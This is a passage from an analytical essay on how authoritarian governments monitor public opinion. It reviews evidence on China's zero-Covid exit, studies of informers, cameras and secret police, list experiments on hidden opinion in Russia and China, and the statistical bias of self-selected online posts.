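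Officials also add false opinions to the posts being monitored. In 2019 Beijing's High People's Court sought 10,000 accounts on Weibo, a social media platform, and 20,000 on other sites, so that its staff could post comments that seemed to come from 40 cities. Software that counted those comments would report the state's own words as public opinion, just as the SD had reported Goebbels's propaganda back to him. Real users avoid the words they expect the software to detect. After censors blocked the #MeToo hashtag, activists wrote the Chinese words for "rice bunny", which sound like "me too".

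The party still uses informers alongside software. Dimitrov says China has had more informers than East Germany did, and that it keeps them because cameras and social media often don't reveal whether someone means to act against the state.

### Did the leaders know that people hated zero-Covid?

Zero-Covid was China's policy of stamping out every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. On 26 and 27 November 2022, after a deadly fire in a partly locked-down tower block in Xinjiang, people in cities across the country protested against the policy. Some in Shanghai called on Xi and the party to step down. By 8 December the government had abandoned zero-Covid.

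Dimitrov argues that the leaders already knew how unpopular zero-Covid was, and that the protests gave them a pretext to end it and appear responsive. He has no internal documents from 2022 to prove this, but public events support his argument. In April, as the NZ Herald reported, Shanghai residents had screamed from their tower blocks at night, and in October banners on a Beijing bridge had called for strikes and for Xi's removal.

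The best evidence is Xi's own speeches, which *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* (Pei, 2023) reviews. In March Xi told the party to overcome "battle fatigue". In May, during Shanghai's two-month lockdown, he called for a struggle against all speech that questioned the policy. He evidently knew that people had doubts, and he treated those doubts as a failure of discipline.

The Diplomat's *Xi Jinping and China's Censorship Trap* (2022) takes the opposite view. It argues that subordinates would not have dared to tell Xi that crowds wanted him gone, because this would have shown that their propaganda had failed. Its main evidence is Xi's mild remark to the president of the European Council, Charles Michel, that "students were frustrated". It reasons that Xi would not have been so lenient if he had heard the slogans.

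But Xi was speaking to a foreign leader and had reason to play the protests down. At home, the authorities detained a number of the organisers. On 28 November the head of domestic security called a meeting at which officials demanded firm action against "hostile forces". The same day, a front-page commentary in *People's Daily* did not mention zero-Covid, though its pseudonymous author had promised a day earlier to maintain the policy "unswervingly". Pei infers that Xi called an emergency meeting of the top leadership on the 27th and ended the policy there. If so, news of the protests reached him within about a day. It is still unknown whether anyone told him what the slogans said about him.

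Pei thinks the economy and the Omicron variant mattered more than the protests. Manufacturing had been shrinking since August, local governments were running short of money, and infections were rising fast despite the restrictions. Xi had won his third term at the party congress in October, so he no longer had to avoid an outbreak in the run-up to it. The leadership had already relaxed some rules on 10 November. In Pei's account, the protests turned a gradual exit from zero-Covid into a sudden one.

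The leaders already knew that millions of people were fed up. The protests also showed them that strangers in many cities would risk saying so together, which no report on the public mood could have shown. Every protester now knew this too. That made delay more dangerous than it had been a week earlier, even if Xi had learned nothing new about the policy's popularity.

The late concession worked, unlike the Shah's in 1978. Most protesters wanted a specific change, which the government could make at once and which saved it money. The police could deal with the few who wanted more. Xi stayed in power, but his monitoring system is only part of the reason, since he had ignored much of what he could have learned from it until the crowds appeared.

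Other information had not reached the top leaders, or had never existed. Pei explains that local officials did not dare to stock up on fever medicine, add hospital beds or push harder to vaccinate the elderly, because doing so would have suggested that they doubted the policy. He calls the system "incapable of a course-correction" until the very end. The government counted 59,938 hospital deaths in the five weeks after it lifted the restrictions. Some academic models put the toll over two months at 1 to 1.5 million.

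## Statistical studies of surveillance, unrest and survival

China's history can't show how much monitoring has helped the party, because no one can observe how the party would have fared without it. Several researchers have instead compared towns, counties or countries with more surveillance to those with less. Nearly all of them measured surveillance by counting informers, secret police officers or cameras, which are much easier to count than mood reports.

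These comparisons can mislead because governments watch some places more closely than others. Suppose a restive town has 20 protests a year and a quiet one has 5. The government puts cameras in the restive town, and its protests fall to 12. Someone comparing the towns afterward would find more than twice as many protests where the cameras are, and might conclude that cameras provoke people. It is just as easy to credit cameras with a decline they didn't cause. If they arrive after an unusual wave of protests, the wave would probably have died down anyway.

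### Where governments watch most closely

After the East German uprising of June 1953, the party leadership split over how to prevent another. One faction, including the head of the Stasi, wanted to give people more food and consumer goods, while the party leader, Walter Ulbricht, wanted more repression. In *Regime Structures, Intra-Elite Factions and the Problem of Authoritarian Control*, Thomson used secret supply figures from 1955 and 1956 to find out whether providing more goods could have worked.

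Planners in Berlin sent more food to regions with many industrial workers and to regions that had been restive. Chemnitz, where 49 per cent of workers had blue-collar jobs, got 48 eggs per person in 1956, while Neubrandenburg, with about 25 per cent, got 12. But within regions, the food didn't reach the right districts. In a sample of 50 districts, supplies of butter, meat, milk, eggs and sugar bore no clear relation to earlier unrest. Flour supplies did, but the most restive districts got only about a kilogram more per person than the calm ones. Thomson shows that the Stasi, by contrast, concentrated its informers in the districts that had rebelled.

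The leaders knew which districts had rebelled without needing a mood report, but they had no way to supply those districts with eggs, so better information about people's grievances would have helped little. Thomson also thinks the informers helped prevent a second uprising, but the figures show only where the Stasi placed them. The calm could be explained equally well by the Soviet troops, who had crushed the first uprising and were still in the country.

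Police in China also respond to unrest by buying equipment. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats from a database of news reports for 2014 to 2020 with police contracts for facial recognition in 344 prefectures, the districts between province and county. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation, or 18 more events in a quarter, was followed by about 0.7 more police contracts in the next quarter, a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations. The average prefecture had only 2.4 events a quarter, so an increase of 18 would be extreme in most places.

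Something else, such as a booming local economy, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To rule this out, Beraja and colleagues used the weather as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects unrest but should not otherwise affect what the police buy. For example, on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, thunder helped predict whether a prefecture would have unrest too. Purchases rose by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations after unrest that the weather could explain. The calculation involves some random choices, and when the researchers repeated it 100 times with different ones, the median estimate was lower, at 0.24, though every version showed an increase.

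The purchases also help improve the technology. Two years after winning their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49 per cent more software than they otherwise would have, including products for commercial customers.

### Does surveillance reduce protest?

Because the police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, Beraja and colleagues couldn't simply compare unrest in places with and without it. Instead, they found that weather that usually favours unrest had less effect where the police already owned more of the technology. An extra standard deviation of facial recognition cut the effect by about a quarter, and an extra standard deviation of facial recognition and cameras together cut it by more than half. Cameras alone made no difference, perhaps because officers learn little from pictures of people they can't identify.

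Hospitals, schools and state banks also bought facial recognition, but their purchases had no such effect. This makes it less likely that the police result just reflects modern or competent local government. Censorship could still distort the result if the police forces that buy the most technology also keep the most protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues doubt this because they found much the same pattern for protests, demands and threats, even though censors consider some of these more sensitive than others.

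The reduction applies only to the part of unrest that varies with the weather, so it is much smaller than it sounds. In average weather, more facial recognition made almost no difference to unrest, and prefectures had more unrest when their police had built up larger stocks of both facial recognition and cameras, presumably because the police had expected trouble. The researchers don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

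*Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl, 2024) also suggests that surveillance reduces protest. It records which of 111 non-democratic countries had a secret police force in each year from 1962 to 2010. Its main analysis compares each country's years with a secret police force to its years without one, and adjusts for events that affected the whole world, such as the end of the Cold War. Protest was lower in the years with a secret police force, by more than it fell in South Africa after the country's first multiparty election in 1994.

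Countries often acquire or abolish a secret police when the regime changes, though, and a new regime differs from the old one in many other ways. When Choulis and colleagues compared only years under the same regime, the estimate became less certain. This test is stricter, but it draws on fewer regimes, because many had a secret police either throughout their rule or never.

Hager and Krakowski (2021), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, reached the opposite conclusion about communist Poland. They counted secret police officers in the 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, an industrial region in the south, and 276 protests there by the Solidarity trade union between 1980 and 1986. Each additional officer in a municipality was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest, or 0.16 when they compared each municipality only with itself over time.

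Hager and Krakowski offer two reasons why spying might provoke protest. It made people angry, as 62 testimonies by dissidents suggest. It also made them suspect one another, so opponents of the regime had to prove that they weren't informers. Open resistance was more convincing proof than private assurances, which gave some people a reason to protest before others did. One man went on a public hunger strike to show that he wasn't an informer.

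Another possibility is that the police sent officers wherever they expected strikes. Hager and Krakowski tried to rule this out by using Catholic priests' collaboration with the secret police as an instrumental variable. In the regime's early years, the secret police blackmailed or persuaded some priests to spy on their parishioners, and these priests helped recruit further informers. The Church had usually assigned the priests before this began and couldn't have known who would give in, so it was largely chance whether a town had a priest the police could recruit. Towns with a recruited priest had more officers later on, and also appeared to have more protests.

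This part of the evidence has since become much weaker. In a correction to *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2024) reported that they had left local characteristics such as wealth out of one stage of the calculation. When they included them in both stages, the estimated effect of an additional officer on protest fell from 0.154 standard deviations to 0.038, with a margin of error of about 0.1. The true effect could therefore be a modest increase in protest, no change or a small decrease. They point out that the corrected test uses few observations and is only one of several they ran, but the others are less able to rule out that the police had anticipated the strikes.

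Their other main finding, that there was less sabotage in places with more officers, still held after the correction. Poles had to do unpaid Saturday work that was voluntary only in name, and many signed the attendance list and then did nothing. Hager and Krakowski treated low output on these days as a measure of sabotage. They think dissidents avoided sabotage to avoid giving the regime an excuse for violence. A simpler explanation is that people shirk less when somebody is watching.

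### Is the disagreement real?

After the correction, Poland is weak evidence that surveillance increases protest. Even if the original finding was right, it could be consistent with the comparison of countries. Choulis and colleagues studied the effect of having a secret police at all, while Hager and Krakowski studied the effect of having more officers in one town than another, in a country where everyone already knew about the secret police. A secret police could frighten a whole nation, while an additional officer in one town could mainly annoy people. By the 1980s about a quarter of Poles also belonged to Solidarity, so an angry Pole had far more potential allies than most people under a dictatorship.

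The type of surveillance may matter too. Poles who suspected a colleague of informing could direct their anger at a person, which is harder to do with a camera or a computer program. In later research, the political scientist Xu Xu used an experiment, a national survey and the aftermath of a 2015 explosion in the Chinese city of Tianjin (summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar*, 2022). Both digital surveillance and surveillance by people discouraged political participation, but Xu argues that the digital kind is less intrusive and can therefore expand quickly without much resistance. If so, the anger that Hager and Krakowski describe may be a poor guide to how people will react to digital surveillance.

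### More arrests and less welfare

In an earlier paper, *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), Xu studied what governments do with the information. The paper starts with a ruler who knows that some people are radical opponents but not who they are. He can't arrest them, so he spends money on welfare and public services for everyone. This keeps moderates content, and the radicals can't organise a large protest without them. Once surveillance reveals who the radicals are, arresting them becomes cheaper than keeping everyone else content. Better information should therefore lead to more arrests and less welfare.

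The opposite should happen if a government uses surveillance mainly to learn what people want. For example, a report that a county is angry about its hospital should lead to more spending on the hospital. Xu's study therefore comes closer than the others to testing whether governments use information about their people to respond to public mood or to find individual opponents.

The test case is China's Golden Shield Project, a police system that linked population databases to hotel, internet café and ticket-office records. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop him. It also searched websites and forums for keywords and reported public sentiment.

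About 40 prefectures had completed the first phase by 2005, and some 280 finished later. Xu compared the change in spending between the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes any permanent difference between the groups but is reliable only if their spending would otherwise have changed in parallel. Xu estimated that counties with the completed system spent 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they would have without it. A second method, which adjusts for each county's spending the year before, gave 3.6 per cent, and Xu treated the two figures as the upper and lower limits of the effect.

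Welfare spending grew more slowly in the same counties. On average, each spent about 29 million yuan more on security, 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture than the comparison predicts. Education spending was also about 4 million lower, but that estimate is too uncertain to show a real difference. With education included, the total shortfall was nearly 60 per cent larger than the increase in security spending, so Xu argues that the police budget wasn't simply crowding out welfare.

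Arrests also increased. The project's second phase brought networks of street cameras to some 660 counties and urban districts between 2008 and 2012. Using a database of political prisoners kept by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body, Xu found about 0.1 more arrests a year in each of these places. The average for all counties was 0.13 a year, so the number nearly doubled.

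Xu's results on arrests are more convincing than those on welfare. Arrests had followed almost the same path in both groups of counties before the cameras arrived, and the result holds when Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where arrests are unusually common, are excluded. The evidence on spending covers only two years after the first phase was complete. Xu also identified the early prefectures from a list of police bureaus that the ministry had honoured for excellent work, and an ambitious bureau might have obtained a bigger budget even without the system.

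In studying public services, Xu uses farm production as a stand-in for government support of agriculture. Counties with street cameras produced about 12 per cent less cotton and about 11 per cent less oil crops than the comparison predicts. But these counties may also have been turning farmland into towns faster than the others, and Xu's controls for population and industry may not fully capture that.

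By 2017, arrests in the camera counties had fallen back to the level elsewhere. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that surveillance gets people in China to follow everyday rules by making them watch themselves and each other, but that the effect weakens as people get used to it and learn what they can get away with.

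Mehrl and Choulis (2023), in *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression*, also found more repression in countries with secret police. They compared non-democratic countries from 1950 to 2018 using a scale of how far governments respected people's physical safety. Countries with secret police scored 0.35 to 0.49 points lower than those without, nearly half a standard deviation. The difference appeared mainly in a secret police force's first three years, or where at least two rival armed forces existed alongside it.

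Mehrl and Choulis think a new force has to frighten people to build a reputation, after which it can rely largely on that reputation. They think a force with rivals has to keep finding enemies to justify its budget. They call the association between secret police and repression robust but "not clearly causal". Part of it follows from their definition, which counts an agency as secret police only if it uses methods such as torture or indefinite detention. The result isn't true by definition alone, because they measured how severe repression was overall, but the definition excludes peaceful intelligence agencies that might have weakened it.

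A force that invents enemies to protect its budget also gives its ruler bad information. The SD rewarded its men for uncovering hostility, and if Mehrl and Choulis are right, secret police with rivals commonly face this pressure. Setting up several security services to check each other might then give the ruler more warnings without making them more accurate.

### How informers changed the people they watched

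The effects of informers can outlast the regime that recruited them. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2020) compared East German counties with different numbers of Stasi informers per head. It focused on neighbouring counties on either side of an administrative border, where living conditions were similar but the Stasi's regional offices had recruited at different rates. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted each other and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. An earlier version, summarised in IZA's *The Long Shadow of Stasi Spying*, estimated that election turnout would have been 1.8 percentage points higher without the spying.

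Lichter and colleagues measured trust only after the regime had fallen. By then many East Germans had learned from the Stasi's files who had informed on them, which may have destroyed some of their trust. If people already trusted each other less under communism, the informers may have helped the regime regardless of what they reported, because it is risky to plan a protest with people you don't trust. But distrust would also have made people less candid, which could have made reports on public mood less accurate.

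### Fewer protests and longer rule

The studies of Poland and China can't directly measure whether surveillance keeps a regime in power. Beraja and colleagues could compare unrest in hundreds of prefectures, and Xu could compare nearly 3,000 counties, but the same party rules all of them. If it falls, it will lose power in every county, whether or not the county has cameras. These studies contain thousands of observations of spending, arrests or unrest but only one of the regime's survival.

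Fewer protests do not necessarily mean longer rule, either. If a government faced 40 small protests a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of growing into a revolt that overthrew it, its risk of falling would be about 4 per cent a year, and it could expect to last about 25 years. If surveillance prevented a quarter of the protests and nothing else changed, the risk would fall to about 3 per cent, and the government could expect to last about 33 years.

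But a government can also learn from small protests which grievances are serious, and surveillance may stop it from learning this in time. If each of the 30 remaining protests became twice as likely to turn into a revolt, the risk would rise to 6 per cent and the government could expect to last only about 17 years. With these numbers, surveillance shortens the government's rule if it makes each remaining protest over a third more likely to escalate. None of these studies measures the chance of escalation, which would be very hard to estimate because large revolts are so rare.

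Studies can measure regime survival directly by comparing countries where regimes fell with countries where they lasted. According to *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, which proposes a framework for studying digital dictatorship, several researchers have examined how new technologies affect regime duration or the likelihood of protest. But these findings still need a theory that connects the technology to rulers' goals in using it.

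Selection is a serious problem here too. A regime that lasts longer has more years to buy surveillance equipment, and a rich one can afford both the equipment and generous pensions. Surviving regimes could therefore have more digital surveillance than fallen ones even if it did nothing to help them survive. But if the most threatened regimes buy the most, a comparison could make useful technology look ineffective.

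Chinese procurement notices could support a study of mood reporting itself, because they show which local offices bought online opinion monitoring and when. A researcher could compare early and late buyers, as Xu did with the Golden Shield. After the purchase, spending on whatever people complained about should rise if the reports help officials respond to grievances, whereas arrests should rise if officials mainly use them to find critics. The study would work best with offices that bought monitoring but not cameras or facial recognition, because otherwise it couldn't separate the effect of knowing the public mood from that of identifying individuals.

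## Survey evidence on what people hide and who stays silent

A government that spends more on hospitals after it starts monitoring opinion may still be responding only to what people dare to say. What they leave unsaid is hard to find out, because someone who hides an opinion from the state has good reason to hide it from survey researchers too. The list experiment partly solves this problem by letting people admit to an opinion without anyone being able to tell that they hold it.

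### How a list experiment works

In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) explain the method with a survey they ran in Russia in January 2015. Interviewers showed half of the respondents a list of three politicians and asked how many of them they supported, but not which ones. The other half saw the same three names plus Vladimir Putin, so someone who answered "two" did not reveal whether they supported him. The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average, and the second supported 1.92. Because respondents were assigned to the lists at random, the difference of 0.81 should be due to Putin, which means that about 81 per cent of respondents supported him.

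This protection fails for anyone who supports everybody or nobody on the longer list. The method is also imprecise, because the answers vary with people's opinions of the other three politicians. With about 1,600 respondents, the direct question gave a range of 85 to 88 per cent for Putin's support, while the list gave a range of 70 to 91 per cent.

### Did Russians hide their opinion of Putin?

In January 2015, 86 per cent of respondents said they supported Putin when interviewers asked directly, compared with estimates of 81 per cent from the list and 79 per cent from a second list made up of past leaders. In *Is Putin's popularity real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) concluded from these surveys and a similar round in March that his support was largely genuine.

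The researchers repeated the experiment between November 2020 and June 2021. Russian agents had poisoned the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in August 2020, and the authorities arrested him in January 2021 when he returned from treatment abroad. The gap was much larger this time. In March 2021, 63 per cent of respondents supported Putin when asked directly, but the estimates from two lists were 40 and 44 per cent. This could be read as evidence that frightened Russians were hiding their opposition and that most of the country no longer supported him.

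But Frye and colleagues had also used the method to ask about people Russians had no obvious reason to pretend to like, including Fidel Castro of Cuba, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had run for president as a Communist.

| Survey | Person | Support when asked directly | Support by list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Putin | 86–88% | 79–81% |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% |
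| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40–44% |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46–48% |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% |
| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30% | 18% |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% |

In March 2021, the list method lowered measured support for Castro about as much as for Putin, probably because people undercount when a list gets longer, which researchers call artificial deflation. If Castro's gap measures this effect, subtracting it from Putin's leaves almost nothing in March 2021 and about seven points in June 2022, which is within the margin of error. Frye and colleagues also tried lists of statements, such as "I usually read more than one newspaper or journal in a week", but the gaps grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

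They think Putin was probably about as popular as the ordinary polls suggested, though they can't rule out some pretence. The fault might affect some politicians more than others, so Castro's gap may be a poor guide to Putin's. Other researchers' list experiments have generally found more pretence about voting for Putin than about supporting him.

The results for Navalny are also a reason for caution. In early 2021, 20 to 22 per cent of respondents supported him when asked directly, and the lists gave 15 to 23 per cent. If the lists understated his support as much as they seem to have understated Castro's, he had many supporters who wouldn't admit it. Ordinary polls could then have been roughly right about the president but too low for his main opponent.

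The surveys may also have captured the direction of change correctly. Between June 2021 and June 2022, a period that included the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin's support rose by 15 percentage points when people were asked directly and by 15 to 17 points in the list experiments. If the fault in the lists stayed the same over that period, he did become more popular.

### List experiments in China

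In direct surveys, around 90 per cent of Chinese people usually say that they trust or support the national government. List experiments give lower figures, but they disagree about how much lower. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang 2022) cites a nationally representative survey from 2012–13 in which trust was 92 per cent under direct questioning and only slightly lower, at 88 per cent, in the list experiment. The interviews were face to face, and in such interviews people sometimes count the items on their fingers, which reveals their answers.

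Online surveys have found larger gaps. In *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, Robinson and Tannenberg (2018) ran four list experiments on support for the regime and found that direct questions overstated it by 16 to 22 points. Hickel's *Support for government in China* reports that, in the version they published the following year, the list method put confidence in the national government at 66 per cent. Nicholson and Huang put the gap in that version at 25 points, so about 91 per cent must have expressed confidence when asked directly.

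In two online surveys of about 2,000 people each in June and November 2020, roughly 94 per cent said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly. Estimated support was only 65 to 70 per cent when respondents saw a list of statements and reported how many they agreed with, but not which ones. Support for the proposition that China's system of government is best was over 85 per cent by direct question and just over 50 per cent by list. Even the lower figures may be too high, because people who answer online may suspect that the state can see what they type.

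Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 people online in the spring of 2018, soon after China abolished the term limit for its president. Trust in the central government was 90 per cent when they asked directly and 77 per cent in a list experiment. For local government, the figures were 72 and 67 per cent. Among people who took a side on abolishing the term limit, 60 per cent supported it when asked directly but only 37 per cent did in the list experiment. Another 464 people said they neither supported nor opposed it. The list experiment put support among them at 44 per cent, so many of them were probably quiet opponents.

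The margins of error are about 20 points either way on each list figure, too wide to be sure of the order. The order does make sense, since criticising Xi's plan to stay in office was riskier than criticising a county government. Given the Russian results for Castro and Brezhnev, a gap of 15 or 20 points is weak evidence of fear by itself. Across 21 studies in authoritarian countries, direct questions overstated support for the regime by 14 points on average, and some of this could be undercounting.

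In the 2020 surveys, only 8 per cent of the people who said they wouldn't protest against the government gave fear as the reason when asked directly. In the list experiment, nearly 40 per cent of respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting. Undercounting can't explain this gap, because the list figure was the higher one. Careless answers could have raised the list figure somewhat, and Frye and colleagues mention an online list experiment on Putin whose results were too high. Still, the gap is better evidence of hidden fear than any of the figures on support.

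The same surveys show how fear can mislead a government about who is discontented. When asked directly, members of ethnic minorities were more likely than the Han majority to say they supported Xi. When asked through a list, which hides individual answers, their estimated support was about 20 points lower than that of the Han. An official who relied on the direct answers would have worried about the wrong group. Bulgaria's government similarly knew least about its Turkish citizens.

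### What refusals reveal

Survey respondents who don't want to praise or criticise a government can say they don't know. Shen and Truex used such non-answers to build a self-censorship index from the World Values Survey, which asks the same questions in many countries. The index is the average share of respondents who didn't answer three questions about the government, democracy and human rights, minus the average share who didn't answer three less sensitive ones, such as how satisfied they were with their lives. If 9 per cent skip the political questions and 4 per cent skip the others, the index is 0.05.

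The index averaged 0.022 in authoritarian countries and 0.014 in full democracies, a difference of less than one percentage point. *Online Appendix for On the Measurement of Preference Falsification using Nonresponse Rates* lists scores at or very near zero for Singapore, Rwanda, Kazakhstan and Zimbabwe in their most recent surveys. China scored unusually high, with 0.050, 0.117 and 0.075 in three surveys between 2001 and 2013, but democratic Japan reached 0.086 in 2010. Shen and Truex doubted that citizens of most dictatorships were pretending on a large scale, because if they feared these questions, more of them should have avoided answering.

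This reasoning works only if refusing to answer is safe. Everyone in a dictatorship knows which answer the government wants, so "don't know" may look disloyal too. The appendix tests the index on simulated countries where people answer on a scale from 1 (most critical) to 5 (most favourable), with "don't know" at 3. Each person compromises between his true opinion and the answer the government wants, depending on how much he dislikes lying and how much punishment he expects.

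Suppose a man's true answer is 1 and his dislike of lying has a weight of 0.5. If the expected punishment has a weight of 0.1, his answer is (0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = 1.7, which rounds to mild criticism. At a weight of 0.5, his answer is 3 and he says he doesn't know. At 1, his answer is 3.7 and he expresses some support. Refusals therefore become more common as repression increases from a low level, then less common as it becomes severe, so a very harsh country can have the same score as a free one.

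Uzbekistan's score in 2011 was 0.010. Fewer than 3 per cent of respondents there said they lacked confidence in the government, and fewer than 2 per cent declined to answer. It's hard to believe that so few Uzbeks had complaints. Nobody refused to answer sensitive questions in the East German surveys that Coffey describes, so those results would have looked just as reassuring.

Saudi Arabia is a useful comparison because its leadership was sending mixed signals about one topic in a 2019–20 survey, normal relations with Israel. About 90 per cent of Saudis were positive about the political situation in their country, and 9 per cent gave no answer. When asked about relations with Israel, 29 per cent gave no answer. Many may have kept quiet because they couldn't tell which answer was safe, though some may have been undecided.

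In China, different groups seem to hide their views in different ways. Older, rural and less educated people were more likely to leave political questions unanswered, while Robinson and Tannenberg found that younger, urban and wealthy people overstated their support the most. Women did both more than men. An analyst who used refusals to find where fear distorted the results would therefore miss many people who gave the safe answer instead.

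### Who speaks at all

All of these surveys leave out people who won't talk to an interviewer. In the Russian surveys from 2020 to 2022, the cooperation rate was between 43 and 54 per cent, and a list experiment can't reveal what the others thought. A government that reads social media has even less control over whom it hears from, because people decide whether to post.

Some people keep quiet because of the state, and others because they worry about their fellow citizens. Elvin Ong (2019), in *Online Repression and Self-Censorship*, argues from evidence in Southeast Asia that when governments arrest and prosecute online activists, other people censor themselves. *Reputational Self-Censorship*, which draws on discussions on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, describes people who withhold their real views to avoid social sanctions from other users. Many people are also silent because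 they aren't interested in discussing politics online.

None of this would matter if the people who posted had the same opinions as everyone else. The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for the error when they don't:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population who post, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion, a measure of how much people differ. For a yes-or-no question that splits the population evenly, σ is 0.5. The term ρ is the correlation between posting and holding the opinion in question, and it is zero if supporters and critics of the government are equally likely to post.

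Meng's formula is exact. The average opinion among people who post differs from the population average by the covariance between posting and opinion, divided by f. Posting is a yes-or-no variable with standard deviation √(f(1 − f)), so the covariance is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ. Dividing this by f gives the formula.

Suppose that 10 million people in a country of 100 million post about the government. Suppose also that the country is evenly split between supporters and critics, and that the correlation between posting and supporting the government is 0.05. Then f, the share of people who post, is 0.1 and √(0.9 / 0.1) is 3, so the error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.075. The posts show 57.5 per cent support when the true figure is 50 per cent.

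A correlation of 0.05 means that 11.5 per cent of supporters post and 8.5 per cent of critics do. This difference is modest, but it makes an estimate from the 10 million posters about as inaccurate as one from a random sample of about 44 people, whose typical error would also be about 0.075 (0.5 / √44), or 7.5 percentage points. An analyst who treated the posters as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points, when the actual error is about 240 times as large.

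With the same correlation, more people posting would help, but slowly:

| Share of people who post | Supporters who post | Critics who post | Error in estimated support | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 24.9 points | 4 |
| 10% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 7.5 points | 44 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 2.5 points | 400 |
| 90% | 91.5% | 88.5% | 0.8 points | 3,600 |

Meng compares random sampling to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough if the pot is well stirred. Random selection keeps the correlation between whether people are in the sample and what they would answer at around 0.0001 in a population of 100 million. When people select themselves, the correlation can be much larger.

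The figure of 0.05 is an assumption, and the true correlation could be smaller. Meng estimated it at about −0.005 for Americans who said they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016, meaning that Trump's voters were slightly less likely to be recorded in the survey. In the example of 10 million people, a correlation of that size would cause an error of less than one point. But it can still make a survey much less accurate when fewer people respond. Answers from 2.3 million Americans, 1 per cent of eligible voters, would have been about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

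Meng could estimate the correlation because the United States then held an election. Nobody can work it out from posts alone, because the data include only people who posted. A ruler who rigs elections, as East Germany's leaders did in 1989, therefore loses one of the few ways to find out how misleading the posts are.

### A quarter of a million answers a week

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, tested Meng's argument on a question with a known answer. Between January and May 2021, three surveys asked American adults whether they had received a Covid-19 vaccine, and the results could be checked against the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of doses. The largest recruited people through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week.

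One survey put the share of vaccinated adults at 70 per cent by the end of May 2021, while the CDC's figure was 53 per cent, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to 'big data paradox,' Harvard researchers say* (2021). A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks was 14 points too high. The smallest survey, by Axios and Ipsos, had about 1,000 responses each time but was within about four points. Ipsos had recruited its panel from randomly chosen addresses and provided internet access to people who had none.

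Because the country has roughly 250 million adults, a correlation of about 0.01 between answering the Facebook survey and being vaccinated is enough to produce a 17-point error. Bradley and colleagues calculated that each week's 250,000 responses in April were worth fewer than ten from a random sample. Even allowing for a 5 per cent error in the CDC's count, the Facebook survey was at least 14 points too high.

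Analysts usually try to correct for uneven response rates by giving more weight to groups who rarely respond. The Facebook survey had far too few people without a college degree, and its organisers didn't weight for education. The Census Bureau weighted for both education and race, but its estimate of vaccination was still far too high. Weighting can't correct the estimate if, among less educated people, those who answer surveys are more likely to get vaccinated than those who don't answer.

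The Facebook survey's organisers had meant it mainly for comparing places and tracking changes, rather than measuring the national level. But its error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated the increase in vaccination. Its ranking of the states correlated only weakly with the CDC's in March, at 0.31, though this rose to 0.78 by May. A government that used the March data to decide where to send help would have made many poor choices.

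A ruler who relies on posts for early warning faces a worse version of this problem, because discontent and fear can rise together. Suppose support falls from 50 to 40 per cent during a crackdown in a country of 100 million. Before the crackdown, 10 per cent of supporters and 10 per cent of critics post. Afterwards, supporters post at the same rate, but only 6 per cent of critics do. If each person posts once, there are now 4 million posts from supporters and 3.6 million from critics. Judging by the posts, support appears to have risen from 50 to 53 per cent, when it has actually fallen to 40.

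### Reading every post correctly

Meng's formula assumes that recorded answers are true. The American surveys probably came close to meeting this assumption, since few people had much to fear from a question about vaccination. Under a dictatorship, some of the critics who post will praise the government, and their false praise adds to the error caused by critics who stay silent.

In the earlier example, 5.75 million supporters and 4.25 million critics post. If a fifth of those critics write praise, 6.6 million posts are favourable, and support seems to be 66 per cent instead of 50. Silence accounts for 7.5 points of the error and pretence for 8.5. Where criticism is safer, angry people may post more than contented ones, and the two errors can partly cancel out. If 5.75 million critics and 4.25 million supporters posted, and a fifth of the critics still wrote praise, support would seem to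 be 54 per cent, which is close to the true figure only by luck.

A report that estimates the ruler's support at 66 per cent could still correctly show that most complaints are about hospitals, and he could act on that. But if he planned to make concessions only when his support fell below 60 per cent, the estimate would lead him to make none.

He could overcome much of the silence by interviewing 1,000 people chosen at random, if most of them agreed to talk, but they might still lie to him. A program that read all 10 million posts and understood them perfectly would be subject to both silence and lying. It would report 66 per cent support unless it could also infer opinions that people had never stated.

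## Tests of language models as readers of opinion

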